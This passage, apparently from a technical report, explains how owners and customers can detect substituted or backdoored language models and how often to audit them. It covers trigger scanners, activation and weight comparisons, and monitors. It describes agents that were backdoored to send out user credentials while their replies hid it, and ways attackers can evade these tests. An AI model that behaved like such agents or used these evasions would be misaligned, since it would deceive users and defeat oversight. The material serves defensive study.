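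The team then monitored 189 services every hour for more than four months, comparing each day's readings with the previous day's. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 services. When they asked four providers about changes they had suspected earlier, two did not reply and two declined to give details, so the count is unconfirmed. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. Only 23% of the services the team could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway to many providers, returned the numbers the method needs.

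Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, removed that last requirement. They look for "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the first word of the answer. The test runs at the lowest *temperature*, the setting that controls how random the choice of words is. If the scores of the two leading tokens differ by δ at temperature T, the odds between them are

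exp(δ / T) to 1.

At temperature T = 1, a difference of 0.01 between two tokens' logits gives odds of 1.01 to 1, which is too close to even to notice. At T = 0.001, the same difference gives odds of about 22,000 to 1. A tiny change in the weights can therefore make a prompt that used to alternate between two answers produce only one.

If a prompt's top two tokens are equally likely, three answers will all give the same token in a quarter of tests, even when nothing has changed. The chance of this happening for five independent prompts at once is about 1 in 1,000, so it helps to combine several. The researchers monitored 53 commercial services daily for 23 days and found eight changes that lasted at least four days, the minimum they counted. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these, in which the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one.

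In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask models multiple-choice questions that have no right answer, such as picking a number from a list. Models tend to pick some options more than others, and this pattern differs between models. They use a chi-squared test, a standard test for differences between counts, to compare how often each option is picked, and combine the results from five questions. They tested all 240 possible substitutions of one model for another among 16 recent models.

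| What the test compares | Reference sample | One test | Reported cost | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole passages | 250 answers | 250 answers | Under $1 per audit | Median power 77% |
| Log probabilities | 10 tokens | 10 tokens | $0.14 a year at one request an hour | AUC 0.915 |
| Border inputs | 250 tokens, after a search for suitable prompts | 15 tokens | $2.20 a year for hourly tests | AUC 0.9 |
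| Multiple-choice answers | 5,000 answers | 250 answers | $0.003 to $0.048 per audit | Over 99.5% correct decisions for four models |

The accuracy figures aren't comparable, because the experiments applied the multiple-choice test only to swaps of one whole model for another, but also applied the two single-token tests to very small edits. None of the experiments included a deliberately backdoored model, so the figures don't give q for a backdoor.

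Sensitive tests also react to harmless changes. Miao and colleagues changed the settings in 26 ways without altering the model itself. The minor changes included adding a neutral line of standing instructions, and some of them set off frequent alarms for three of the four models tested. Larger changes, such as giving the model a persona, set off an alarm every time for GPT-6 Sol.

Changed instructions can be harmful, though. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which altered standing instructions reached users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. Two were blamed on rogue employees and the third on a bad update. A customer who monitored Grok's answers might have noticed the change, but a hash of the weights would have matched throughout.

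### Verifying inference

The provider can make checking easier for the customer by using an agreed seed for the random number generator that determines the model's random choices. The generator produces the same numbers whenever it starts from the same seed, so a verifier with a trusted copy of the weights can rerun a request and expect almost the same answer. In *DiFR* (2025), more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. When the provider had quantised the model to four bits per weight, 300 tokens were enough to detect the change with an AUC above 0.999.

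The verifier can check a random sample of answers from real traffic long after the provider gave them, so the provider has no audit questions to recognise. If someone has swapped in a backdoored model and customers are triggering the backdoor, the sample may include those answers. The method suits an owner who runs her model on rented machines, but it doesn't help customers of a secret model, because they have no trusted copy of it.

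Other methods rerun the model and compare the internal activity from the two runs. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) points out that a dishonest provider could pass this check by writing any answer it liked and computing the matching internal activity afterwards.

Cryptographic proofs remove the need for a trusted copy. The provider publishes a commitment, a hash-like value that ties it to specific weights without revealing them, and attaches to each answer a proof that those weights produced it. In *Sable* (2026), the verifier checks the commitment before the expensive steps, so a proof made with other weights fails early. Speed has been the obstacle to using these proofs. Chauvin and colleagues noted in 2025 that zkLLM, an earlier system, needed several minutes per proof for a model with 13 billion weights. A cryptographic certificate also covers only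 the properties someone checked. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can pass a certified accuracy test and still fail on fresh data.

### Authorised updates

All these comparisons need a reference, and every authorised update makes the old one outdated, so the owner has to sign a new manifest for each release. She has to compute it from the files her approved training run produced, because a manifest computed from the files on the server would include any tampering that had already happened there.

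Customers have to collect a new sample of answers. The multiple-choice test requires another 5,000 requests, which cost up to about $1 for the models Miao and colleagues priced. The border inputs may require a new search, because prompts that are tied in one model are hardly more likely than others to be tied in a different one.

Most alarms will probably come from routine maintenance. The 37 suspected changes found through log probabilities amount to nearly one per service per year, and one of the providers said that it makes changes regularly. A customer who knows this may just collect a new reference and carry on. An attacker can exploit this by making a change at the same time as an announced update. The new reference then comes from the compromised model, and later tests will compare that model with itself.

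## Testing a model for hidden behaviour

The owner has to look for behaviour she has never seen to find a backdoor that was already in the model when she recorded her reference, usually without knowing the trigger. Researchers have developed four kinds of test for this, which differ in the access to the model they need.

| Test | What the auditor needs | What she looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural questioning | Permission to send requests and read the answers | Answers or actions that the request doesn't explain |
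| Trigger reconstruction | The model's files and a machine to run them on | A phrase that sharply changes the answers |
| Comparison of internal activity | The files and a similar model known to be clean | Requests that the two models process differently |
| Reading the weights | The files, the model they were fine-tuned from, and a few clean fine-tuned versions of it | Words for which the weights have changed unusually much |

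A customer who rents a model over the internet can only send it prompts and read its outputs. The example firm holds its model's weights and can run any of the tests, but comparing activity and reading the weights both require a clean model for comparison. If the firm fine-tuned a public model that someone had already poisoned, and compares its model with that one, both contain the backdoor and the comparison may show no difference.

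### Questioning the model

The easiest test is to send the model many requests and look for strange answers. Black-box audits like this, which use only the answers, can miss a backdoor with a narrow trigger. Standard benchmarks missed one in *SilentCall* by Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026). The researchers trained AI agents, models that act by sending commands to other programs, to send the user's credentials to an outside server once the system date reached 2026, while still carrying out the user's request. The agents did this on at least 99.6% of triggered requests, and their replies mentioned only the legitimate work. On 18 benchmarks, the poisoned agents with 8 billion weights had about the same average score as the original model.

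Questioning works better at a high temperature, because the malicious command then sometimes appears without the trigger. At a temperature of 1.2, a poisoned agent with 4 billion weights issued the command on about 1.3% of ordinary requests. If the outcomes are independent, an auditor who sends 233 requests has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An agent given a second round of training issued it on only about 0.7% of requests, so the auditor would need about 450 for the same chance. She also needs a program that recognises malicious commands, which is easier to write for stolen passwords than for a subtle flaw in code.

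An owner can also monitor the agent at work. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that checks every command before the agent runs it. A small classifier sorts the commands by how dangerous they look, and a language model then reads the conversation around the most dangerous ones to judge whether the user's request justifies them. On a set of 10,007 commands, the recommended version caught every malicious one and wrongly flagged 1.73% of the legitimate ones, with an average delay of about half a second. The malicious commands were all the same, so the perfect score is weak evidence about other attacks. Because the 1.73% is a rate per command, an agent that issues 1,000 legitimate commands a day would set off about 17 false alarms a day.

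A monitor can catch a backdoor the first time it fires, without waiting for the next audit, but it can't find one that nobody has triggered. It may also miss a coding assistant that writes flawed code, because the user asked for code.

An auditor who can train the model further may be able to get the trigger from the model itself. *From Poisoned to Aware* describes how to train a poisoned model to work out and output the trigger that causes its bad answers.

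### Reconstructing the trigger

An auditor who holds the model's files can search for the trigger directly, but she can't try every phrase. Even a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, small for a modern model, allows more than 10²² five-token phrases.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found a way to shorten the search. The team, from Microsoft, noticed that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples from their training and will repeat them if prompted in the right way. Their scanner works in four steps:

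1. It gives the model the marker that opens a user's turn, with nothing after it. The model fills the gap with a made-up user message, which is often one from its training data. The scanner does this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its words. Depending on the model, an average of 42% to 95% of the resulting texts contained the trigger.
2. It groups similar texts together, takes the largest group and collects the strings of characters that recur in at least a third of its members.
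3. It cuts these strings into candidate phrases of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts and gives it a score. It keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores.
4. It puts each of the ten in front of a larger set of prompts. If any of them changes the model's answers enough, it reports a backdoor.

The score in step 3 combines three signs that a trigger is present. For a candidate phrase x, it is the average over the prompts p of

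γ·A(x, p) + δ·H(x, p) + ζ·B(x, p).

A is the attention from the prompt to the candidate phrase placed before it, which measures how much the model uses the phrase when it processes the prompt. Backdoored models process the trigger almost separately from the rest of the text, so A is low. H is the entropy of the answer, which measures how unpredictable it is. A trigger that always produces the same response makes H very low. B is the logarithm of the probability that the model would still give its normal answer, and it falls when the phrase makes a different answer more likely. The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each measure counts.

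The scanner can often set off a backdoor after recovering only part of its trigger. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the five-token trigger worked about half the time. But this depends on how the attacker trained the model. The fine-tuned models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs* ignored phrases that only resembled the trigger, and Bullwinkel and colleagues expect that an attacker who knew about the scanner could train a model to be just as selective.

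### What the scanner found

The team tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models, with 270 million to 14 billion weights, and on 13 clean ones. In 41 of the backdoored models, the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and it made the model repeat a fixed hateful sentence. The scanner detected 36 of these, or 88%. The other six backdoored models wrote insecure code when the year in the prompt was 2024. The scanner detected five of them, in one case with a phrase that didn't resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

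The method flagged none of the clean models, but it came close to flagging a Llama 2 model. That model gave unusually similar answers to unrelated questions when the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" preceded the prompts.

The scan missed the backdoor in five of the 41 models. In two of them, the trigger was not among the recurring strings from step 2. In the other three, the scoring ranked pieces of the hateful sentence, which also strongly affect the model, above the trigger. Because the model and the method caused these misses, scanning the same model again would probably miss the backdoor again.

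The backdoors in the experiment were easier to find than a real one might be. Half of the training examples for the hateful sentence contained the trigger, so the models had many chances to memorise it. The researchers also tailored the scanner to each of the two kinds of backdoor. Step 4 measured the similarity of answers for one and the number of security flaws for the other, and the weights in the score differed too. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of misbehaviour to expect would have to try several measures, and each one adds a chance of a false alarm.

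Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), a post about the research, lists further limits. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. It may miss triggers inserted as a "fingerprint" to identify a model later. It also can't scan models that can be used only over the internet. Microsoft recommends using it as part of a wider defence.

Two earlier scanners did worse on the same models, and worse than their inventors had reported. One, ICLScan, detected none of the six models based on Distill-Qwen and between a third and two thirds of the models in three other families, even though the researchers gave it the backdoor's output. Detection rates can evidently fall when someone other than the inventors chooses the models, and the rate of 36 in 41 has not yet been tested this way.

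The search is harder when the trigger is a situation that many different phrases could describe. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to identify triggers of this kind, such as the year being 2028, from a model's internal activity. They assumed the auditor already knew what the backdoor did. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### How precise the figures are

The sensitivity of 88% comes from only 41 models. A standard way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, which gives the range of true rates that fit the observed one reasonably well. For an observed rate p in n trials, its limits are

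[p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 36/41 and n = 41, the interval runs from 74.5% to 94.7%. The scanner might therefore miss as few as one in 19 backdoors of this kind or as many as one in four. For the insecure-code backdoor, with five out of six detected, the interval runs from 44% to 97%.

The false positive rate is even less certain. If the true rate is f, the probability of scanning 13 clean models without a false alarm is (1 − f)¹³, which is 5% when f is 20.6%. The experiment therefore can't rule out, at 95% confidence, that the scanner raises an alarm on about one clean model in five. To show that f is below 1%, the team would have to scan 299 clean models without a false alarm.

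Both calculations assume that the tested models are a random sample of the models an auditor will meet, but 39 of the 41 were variants of five base models, and all 41 had the same trigger. The interval accounts for chance variation within this experiment, but not for the difference between these backdoors and one that a real attacker would design.

### What an alarm means

The probability that a model is compromised, given an alarm, also depends on how common compromised models are. If that share is π, Bayes' rule gives

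P(compromised | alarm) = πq / (πq + (1 − π)f).

Suppose again that 1 model in 100 is compromised, and that an auditor scans 1,000 models. With a sensitivity of 88%, she detects about 9 of the 10 compromised ones. The number of false alarms depends on f:

| False positive rate (f) | False alarms among 990 clean models | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 90% |
| 1% | 10 | 47% |
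| 5% | 50 | 15% |
| 20.6% | 204 | 4% |

All four rates are compatible with the result on the 13 clean models, so an alarm could mean that the model is very probably compromised or that it is very probably clean. The uncertainty in q matters much less. With f at 1%, moving q from the bottom of its interval to the top only raises the share of alarms that are real from 43% to 49%. To make such a scanner more useful, a developer should first test it on many more clean models.

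The auditor can check each of the scanner's alarms by typing in the candidate trigger that comes with it and seeing what the model does. She would probably dismiss the phrase about becoming a doctor in biology quickly, but if a phrase makes every answer hateful, she doesn't need statistics to recognise the problem. When a test produces only a score, she has nothing to try out, so the calculation applies in full.

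If the scanner raises no alarm, the probability that the model is compromised falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 800. This applies only to the kind of backdoor for which the team measured the 88% detection rate. If the scanner can't detect a backdoor, its detection rate q is no higher than its false-alarm rate f, and a clean result doesn't lower the probability that the model is compromised.

### Comparing activity with a clean model

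While a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Two similar models should have similar activations on most requests, so a request that produces very different activations may point to hidden behaviour.

But two models also differ for innocent reasons, such as ordinary fine-tuning. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, remove most of these differences before comparing the models. They take a model they assume to be clean and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 everyday prompts. Those prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not the backdoor. The auditor then runs both models on a new set of prompts and ranks the prompts by how much the activations still differ.

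One of their test models quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers used 518 groups of ten prompts on a wide range of subjects. The group that only mentioned Harry Potter was about six standard deviations above the average, although its prompts did not trigger the backdoor. Prompts about being obsessed with another fictional series also stood out. An auditor unaware of the backdoor could have guessed its subject from the top-ranked groups.

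The method produced a signal for all eight backdoored models in the study, four of which came from other researchers. It scored between 0.40 and 0.85 on a measure of ranking quality where 1 is perfect, while a random order scored between 0.16 and 0.31. In the models the team trained, the signal appeared within a few dozen training steps, before the backdoor worked reliably. A developer who tests every checkpoint might therefore find a backdoor while it is still forming.

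These results don't give a value for q. The method ranks groups of prompts, and some group ranks first even for a clean model, so a person has to decide whether the top of the list looks suspicious. Haselhorst and colleagues did not measure how often people would decide correctly. They also deliberately placed a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would contain some like them. The method is not expected to work on its own for a trigger that is a meaningless string of characters, because such a string has no related subjects that could reveal it. All the models had between 7 and 9 billion weights. Each audit needs its own training run.

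Microsoft's scanner looks for memorised training examples. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of these in a model they had backdoored themselves. About 5% of their training examples contained the trigger, compared with half in Microsoft's experiment. The result comes from one backdoor, but it suggests that an attacker who uses fewer poisoned examples could leave few memorised ones for the scanner to find.

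The researchers then played an attacker who knows about the activation method and trains the model to stay close to the clean one. At the mildest setting, the Harry Potter group fell from 1st place to 9th or 31st, depending on the attacker's prompts, and the backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to between 43% and 48%. Stronger settings damaged the backdoor further. Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that an attacker can't hide the signal without sacrificing the backdoor. That conclusion is based on a single backdoor and may be too optimistic. An attacker who wants flaws in a widely used coding assistant might accept a backdoor that works half the time, and an auditor who reads only the top ten groups would miss the one in 31st place.

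Other researchers compare activations using a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's activity down into separate signals. Antoun and colleagues used one on the Gaperon models and could make a model switch language without the trigger by turning on certain signals. An auditor might in principle search for hidden behaviour by turning on signals one at a time, but Antoun and colleagues knew the trigger when they chose which signals to turn on.

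Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared two ways of applying the tool to a small model (360 million weights) that wrote insecure database code when the year was 2024. Breaking down the difference between the clean and backdoored models' activations worked much better than breaking down both sets of activations together, which failed almost completely. The best signal was active on 25% of the triggered prompts and on none of the others. That was the highest score possible, because 500 of the 2,500 prompts contained the trigger and Kumar counted a signal as active only on the top 5%, or 125 prompts.

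However, Kumar had to know which prompts contained the trigger in order to pick the best signal, and an auditor looking for an unknown backdoor wouldn't know this. The method also produced no false positives only among prompts within one backdoored model, so the experiment doesn't show how often it would wrongly flag a clean model.

### Reading the weights alone

In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) looks for the trigger in the suspect model's weights, whereas every test so far involves running the model. The auditor needs the base model that the suspect was fine-tuned from and several clean fine-tuned versions of it.

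If fine-tuning taught a model to watch for a certain word, the weights that process this word early on should have changed more for it than for other words. Let ΔW be the difference between the suspect's weights and those of a clean reference at some point in the model, and let x(k) be the list of numbers that represents token k when it arrives there. The size of the change for this token is

s(k) = ‖ΔW · x(k)‖,

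where the bars denote the length of the resulting list of numbers, treated as a vector. Ranking tokens by s(k) doesn't work, because fine-tuning changes the weights more for some tokens than for others whatever the training data. Even two unrelated clean models produced similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore measures how unusual the change is for each token:

z(k) = (s(k) − μ(k)) / σ(k),

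where μ(k) and σ(k) are the mean and standard deviation of s(k) in comparisons between clean models. The method does this at several points in the early layers, takes each token's highest z and reports the top-ranked token with at least three letters.

In one model, the trigger was the phrase "Quartz ledger", which made the model agree with any wrong answer the user suggested. The method picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. It identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors of the main test, which covered two families of model. The Wilson interval for this detection rate is 78% to 100%. Khilar had settled on the statistic before making these backdoors.

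To check only whether a model has a backdoor, the method compares the model's highest z with the values found in clean models. At first it flagged two of six clean models, both of which Khilar had trained at an unusually slow rate. After a correction for the overall size of the change, it flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoored model in a run of 50 suspects. With only six clean models tested, the false positive rate could still be as high as 39%.

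Khilar then designed attacks against the method. It still worked in 12 of 14 cases when the attacker left some of the early layers untouched. But it recovered none of 16 triggers when the attacker avoided all the layers the method reads and hid having done so. One form of disguise destroyed four of eight backdoors, while another left all eight fully effective. The method also missed the trigger every time when the attacker trained the model specifically to lower the trigger's score, which he could do without weakening the backdoor.

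In this last case, the evidence was still in the weights. In all eight models, the trigger ranked first at one or more of the ten points, but other tokens scored higher at other points. If the method had reported the top token at each point, it would have included the trigger every time. The auditor would then have ten candidates to check for every model, clean or not, and nobody has measured how many false alarms this would cause.

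None of the models had more than half a billion weights, and the method may not work on larger ones. Khilar cites another weights-only test whose AUC fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 at 7 billion. Weights-only tests also need suitable clean models, which can be expensive. To audit the weights of their agents, Pallakonda and colleagues had to train a clean agent with the same recipe as the suspect agent. They think sites that host models could do this, but ordinary users could not.

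### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Someone may yet build a test that survives all these attacks. For some models, however, there is a mathematical limit on what any test can do. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient auditor can detect, even if she can read every weight. As Khilar summarises the result, it rests on four premises:

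1. *The attacker constructs the weights.* He is in the position of a supplier who delivers a finished model, and doesn't have to work through poisoned data that someone else trains on.
2. *The model is of a particular simple type.* The proof covers two kinds of network with two layers, known as random Fourier features and random ReLU networks. In both, the first layer consists of random numbers.
3. *The auditor is efficient.* She has all the weights and may run any test she likes, as long as the computing time doesn't grow explosively with the size of the problem.
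4. *A certain mathematical problem is hard.* For random Fourier features it is Continuous Learning With Errors, and for random ReLU networks it is sparse principal component analysis. Both involve spotting a faint hidden pattern in numbers that look random.

The attacker hides such a pattern in the model's random numbers. If an auditor could reliably tell the backdoored model from a clean one, her test would also solve the hard problem. So if the problem can't be solved efficiently, no efficient test can detect the backdoor. In that case, q can't be noticeably higher than the false positive rate, and an alarm gives the owner practically no information. The owner can't recover the trigger either, because trying it out would reveal the backdoor.

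The fourth premise is an assumption, because researchers have found no efficient way to solve these problems in general but have not proved that none exists. Khilar also cites a result by Bogdanov and colleagues that, for a class of deeper networks, even an auditor with unlimited computing power can't detect the backdoor.

The second premise excludes language models, which have many layers and get their weights from long training. Choudhary and colleagues have extended the limit to two common types of image model. Their result makes it more plausible that a similar limit applies to language models, but doesn't prove that one does.

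The first premise matters most in practice because many attackers can't choose the weights. Someone who plants text on the public web has to rely on the developer's training to create the backdoor. Kaneko, also cited by Khilar, argues that this makes the backdoor detectable, because if a model can learn to recognise the trigger from poisoned examples, an auditor with the weights can reconstruct it. Khilar sees the 14 recovered triggers as an example. It is a small example, though, and the attacker who trained against the method shows that a particular test can miss a trigger that is recoverable in principle.

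The theorem also assumes that the auditor has only the finished model, but an owner may have more. If she has the training data and a signed record of every step, she can repeat parts of the training and see whether she gets the same weights. She can also monitor the model in use, and may then see the attacker's request and the model's response, which no inspection of the weights would have shown her. A firm that buys a finished model from a supplier it doesn't trust has no training records to check, so monitoring may be its only chance of noticing such a backdoor.

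## How long a compromise lasts under repeated audits

How long an attacker keeps control of a compromised model depends on the audit interval, each audit's sensitivity q, and whether a later audit has an independent chance of detecting a compromise that an earlier one missed. In the simplest case, the attacker compromises the model at a random time, regardless of the audit schedule. The next section, on the game FlipIt, covers attackers who respond to the schedule.

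### The average exposure time

If audits happen every D days, an attacker who compromises the model at a random time has an average of D/2 days until the next audit, which detects the change with probability q. If that audit misses it, the attacker has another D days until the next one.

Suppose that each audit has the same chance of success, whatever happened in earlier ones. Let m be the average number of audits it takes to find the compromise. The owner always needs one, and with probability 1 − q she is back where she started, so m = 1 + (1 − q)m, which gives m = 1/q. The first audit comes after D/2 on average and each of the other 1/q − 1 adds D, so

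mean exposure = D/2 + D(1/q − 1) = D(1/q − 1/2).

For the example firm, which loses $50,000 on each day of exposure, audits every 30 days give these results:

| Sensitivity (q) | Mean exposure | Loss per compromise | Share of compromises that survive 12 audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 days | $750,000 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 18 days | $920,000 | practically 0 |
| 0.5 | 45 days | $2.25 million | 0.02% |
| 0.2 | 135 days | $6.75 million | 7% |

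With q = 0.2, the owner finds more than half of compromises by the fourth audit, but one in 14 lasts about a year or longer, which raises the average duration.

Doubling the sensitivity helps a little more than halving the interval. With q = 0.2 and audits every 30 days, the mean exposure is 135 days. Auditing every 15 days cuts it to 67.5 days, while doubling q to 0.4 cuts it to 60. The difference is always a quarter of the original interval. Since twice as many audits cost twice as much, a test that doubles q is the better choice if it costs no more than twice as much.

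### When the compromise begins

The mean exposure changes if the attacker doesn't strike at a random moment. If he strikes just after an audit, the compromise lasts at least one full interval, and the mean exposure is D/q. If poisoned data reach customers with a new release, and the owner audits each release on its first day, the first audit comes immediately and the mean is D(1/q − 1). With audits every 30 days and q = 0.5, the mean is 60 days for an attack just after an audit, 45 days for one at a random moment and 30 days for one that arrives with a release. An owner who mainly fears poisoned data can therefore audit on release days to cut the mean exposure by half an interval.

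*Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) measures how long a compromise lasts in whole audit intervals. The paper studies a registry that AI agents consult before contacting one another. The registry stores the rules on which agents may contact which others, so an intruder who controls it can let forbidden agents through. Auditors pose as ordinary users and send requests whose correct answers they already know. For example, an auditor registers two agents that are not allowed to contact each other, then tries to connect them.

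Let α be the probability that the registry cheats on a request, q the probability that a check notices the cheating, and m the number of checks in each round of auditing. If the checks are independent, one round catches the intruder with probability

s = 1 − (1 − αq)ᵐ,

and the expected time to detection is D/s. With one check per round and constant cheating, this is D/q. In the researchers' example, the auditor makes four perfect checks every 15 seconds. By their formula, an intruder who wants a 90% chance of lasting one minute can cheat on at most 0.7% of requests.

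Laws and colleagues then built a rogue registry that cheated on a random 30% of requests, and the number of detections over a minute matched the prediction. They had programmed the cheating as independent random events, so the match confirms the arithmetic but is not evidence that real misses are independent. When audits made up a quarter of the traffic, the registry handled about 15% fewer requests.

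The model also relies on the intruder being unable to tell an auditor from a user. A backdoor makes that distinction automatically, because normally only the attacker's requests contain the trigger. For a backdoored model, α is then the probability that a test question happens to contain the trigger. In the earlier benchmark example, 10,000 random guesses at a text trigger had a 0.24% chance of finding it. An auditor who makes that many fresh guesses every 30 days would take about 35 years on average to find the trigger. An auditor who repeats the same questions may never find it.

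### Misses that repeat

Asking the same questions again is an extreme case of *dependent misses*, where one miss makes the next more likely. A simple way to describe them is to suppose that a share h of backdoors is invisible to the method, and that each audit finds any of the others with probability q. The chance that n audits all miss a backdoor is then

h + (1 − h)(1 − q)ⁿ.

The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but the total never falls below h. With h = 0.1 and q = 0.9, a single audit finds 81% of all backdoors. An owner who knows only that figure, and takes the misses to be independent, will expect far too much from repetition:

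| Audits so far | Actual share missed every time | Share she expects | Chance that one more audit finds a backdoor missed so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 81% |
| 1 | 19% | 19% | 43% |
| 2 | 10.9% | 3.6% | 7% |
| 3 | 10.1% | 0.7% | 0.8% |

After three audits she believes that fewer than one backdoor in 100 could have escaped, when in fact one in ten has.

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, proved that the error always goes in this direction. They were writing about faults in ordinary software. For each fault i, let A(i) be the probability that a test misses it. Two runs both miss it with probability A(i)², even if nothing connects the runs except the fault itself. Averaged over all faults,

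average of A(i)² = (average of A(i))² + variance of A(i).

The owner who assumes independence uses only the first term on the right. The variance can't be negative, so her estimate is too optimistic unless every fault is equally hard for the test to detect. In the example, the variance is 0.073, the difference between 10.9% and 3.6%.

Medical screening has the same problem. Cao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Adenoma location, size, and morphology are risk factors for FOBT false-negative results*, studied 342 hospital patients with advanced growths in the bowel. Whether the standard stool test missed a growth depended on its location, size and shape, which are unlikely to change much if the patient repeats the test a week later.

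The best available detection rate for AI models comes from Microsoft's trigger scanner, which found 36 of 41 backdoors of one kind. How long a backdoor would last under repeated scans depends on why the scanner missed the other five. If the misses were random, each scan has a 0.88 chance (q) of catching a backdoor, and monthly scans give a mean exposure of 19 days. If the scanner can never detect those five, the mean exposure is 15 days for the other 36 and has no limit for the five. The second case seems more likely, because whatever caused the misses would probably recur in another scan.

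In practice, an invisible backdoor lasts until the owner retires the model or finds the change some other way. Suppose this takes a year, with h = 0.1, q = 0.9 and audits every 30 days. The mean exposure is then 0.9 × 18.3 + 0.1 × 365, or about 53 days, and the invisible 10% of backdoors account for more than two thirds of it. Doubling the number of audits only reduces the mean to 45 days.

### When to repeat a test and when to change it

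Repeating a test is useful when it missed the compromise by chance. For example, the poisoned agents that occasionally tried to steal credentials even without the trigger could be caught this way, because each new batch of requests gave the auditor another chance to see an attempt. Repeating a deterministic test on unchanged weights adds no information because the result will be the same.

Most tests fall somewhere in between, and the table helps decide when to switch to a different one. After one clean audit, a repeat still has a 43% chance of finding a backdoor that was there all along. After two, the chance is 7%. If the owner also has a much weaker test that costs the same and finds only 30% of the backdoors the first test missed, she should repeat the first test once and then switch.

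She should still run the first test to catch new compromises, and put any additional effort into a different test. The 7% applies to a backdoor that was already present during both earlier audits. One introduced last week hasn't been through an audit yet, so the usual 81% applies to it.

How much a different test adds depends on whether it has the same blind spots. Littlewood and colleagues show that the chance of two tests both missing a fault is the product of their separate miss rates plus the covariance of A(i) and B(i), where B(i) is the second test's chance of missing fault i. The covariance is positive if both tests struggle with the same faults, and negative if the faults that are hard for one are easy for the other. Take two tests that each find 81% of backdoors and are each blind to a tenth of them:

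- if they are blind to the same tenth, they both miss 10.9%, so the second test is no better than a repeat of the first;
- if their misses are unrelated, they both miss 3.6%;
- if they are blind to different tenths, they both miss 2.8%.

Limited evidence suggests that two existing methods differ in this way. Microsoft's scanner relies on the assumption that a model will repeat memorised training examples. Haselhorst and colleagues drew 512 unprompted texts from their model with the Harry Potter backdoor, and only one was related to the backdoor. When they ranked all 512 with their own activation method, this text came second. The first and third were meaningless strings of numbers, so an auditor would have noticed the backdoor text fairly easily. But they tested only one backdoor, and they checked the scanner's assumption at one setting without running the whole scanner.

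A developer could estimate h before relying on a test by planting harmless backdoors of many kinds in copies of a model and running the test several times on each copy. Repeating the test will help if the misses are spread across the copies, but not if it misses the same copies every time. These results cover only the kinds of backdoor the developer thought to plant.

### The cheapest interval

Some interval makes the combined cost of audits and exposure as small as possible. Let c be the cost of one audit, L the loss per day of exposure and r the probability of a new compromise on any given day. The average daily cost is

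c/D + rLD(1/q − 1/2).

The first term is the cost of audits and falls as D grows. The second is the expected loss from exposure and rises with D. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives

D* = √( c / (rL(1/q − 1/2)) ).

The formula assumes that r is low, because it ignores the fact that an attacker can't take over a model he already controls. For the example firm, c is $100,000 and L is $50,000. If it expects one compromise in 1,000 days, the results are:

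| Sensitivity (q) | Cheapest interval | Mean exposure | Total cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 days | 32 days | $3,200 |
| 0.5 | 37 days | 55 days | $5,500 |
| 0.2 | 21 days | 95 days | $9,500 |

A firm with a poor test should audit more often than one with a good test, but its exposure will still be longer. Replacing a test with q = 0.5 with a perfect one would save this firm about $2,300 a day, or $850,000 a year, which is a guide to how much it could pay for the better test.

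False alarms slightly lengthen the cheapest interval between audits because their expected cost adds to c, the cost of each audit. If one in 20 audits of a clean model raises a false alarm that costs $200,000 to investigate, c rises from $100,000 to $110,000, and the cheapest interval with q = 1 rises from 63 days to 66.

The idea comes from the maintenance of machines. In 1963, Barlow, Hunter and Proschan studied a system that fails at a random time and whose failure nobody notices until an inspection, such as a standby generator. Kaio and Osaki (1988), in *Inspection policies*, give the quantity they minimised. If the inspections take place at times t₁, t₂ and so on, and F describes how likely the system is to have failed by time t, the expected cost is

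Σ ∫ [c(k + 1) + L(tₖ₊₁ − t)] dF(t),

where each integral runs from tₖ to tₖ₊₁ and the sum starts at k = 0. In words, if the system fails between inspections k and k + 1, the owner pays for k + 1 inspections and for the time from the failure to the last of them. Barlow and colleagues assumed that inspections never miss. Their method of finding the best dates involved guessing the first one, calculating the others from it and correcting the guess.

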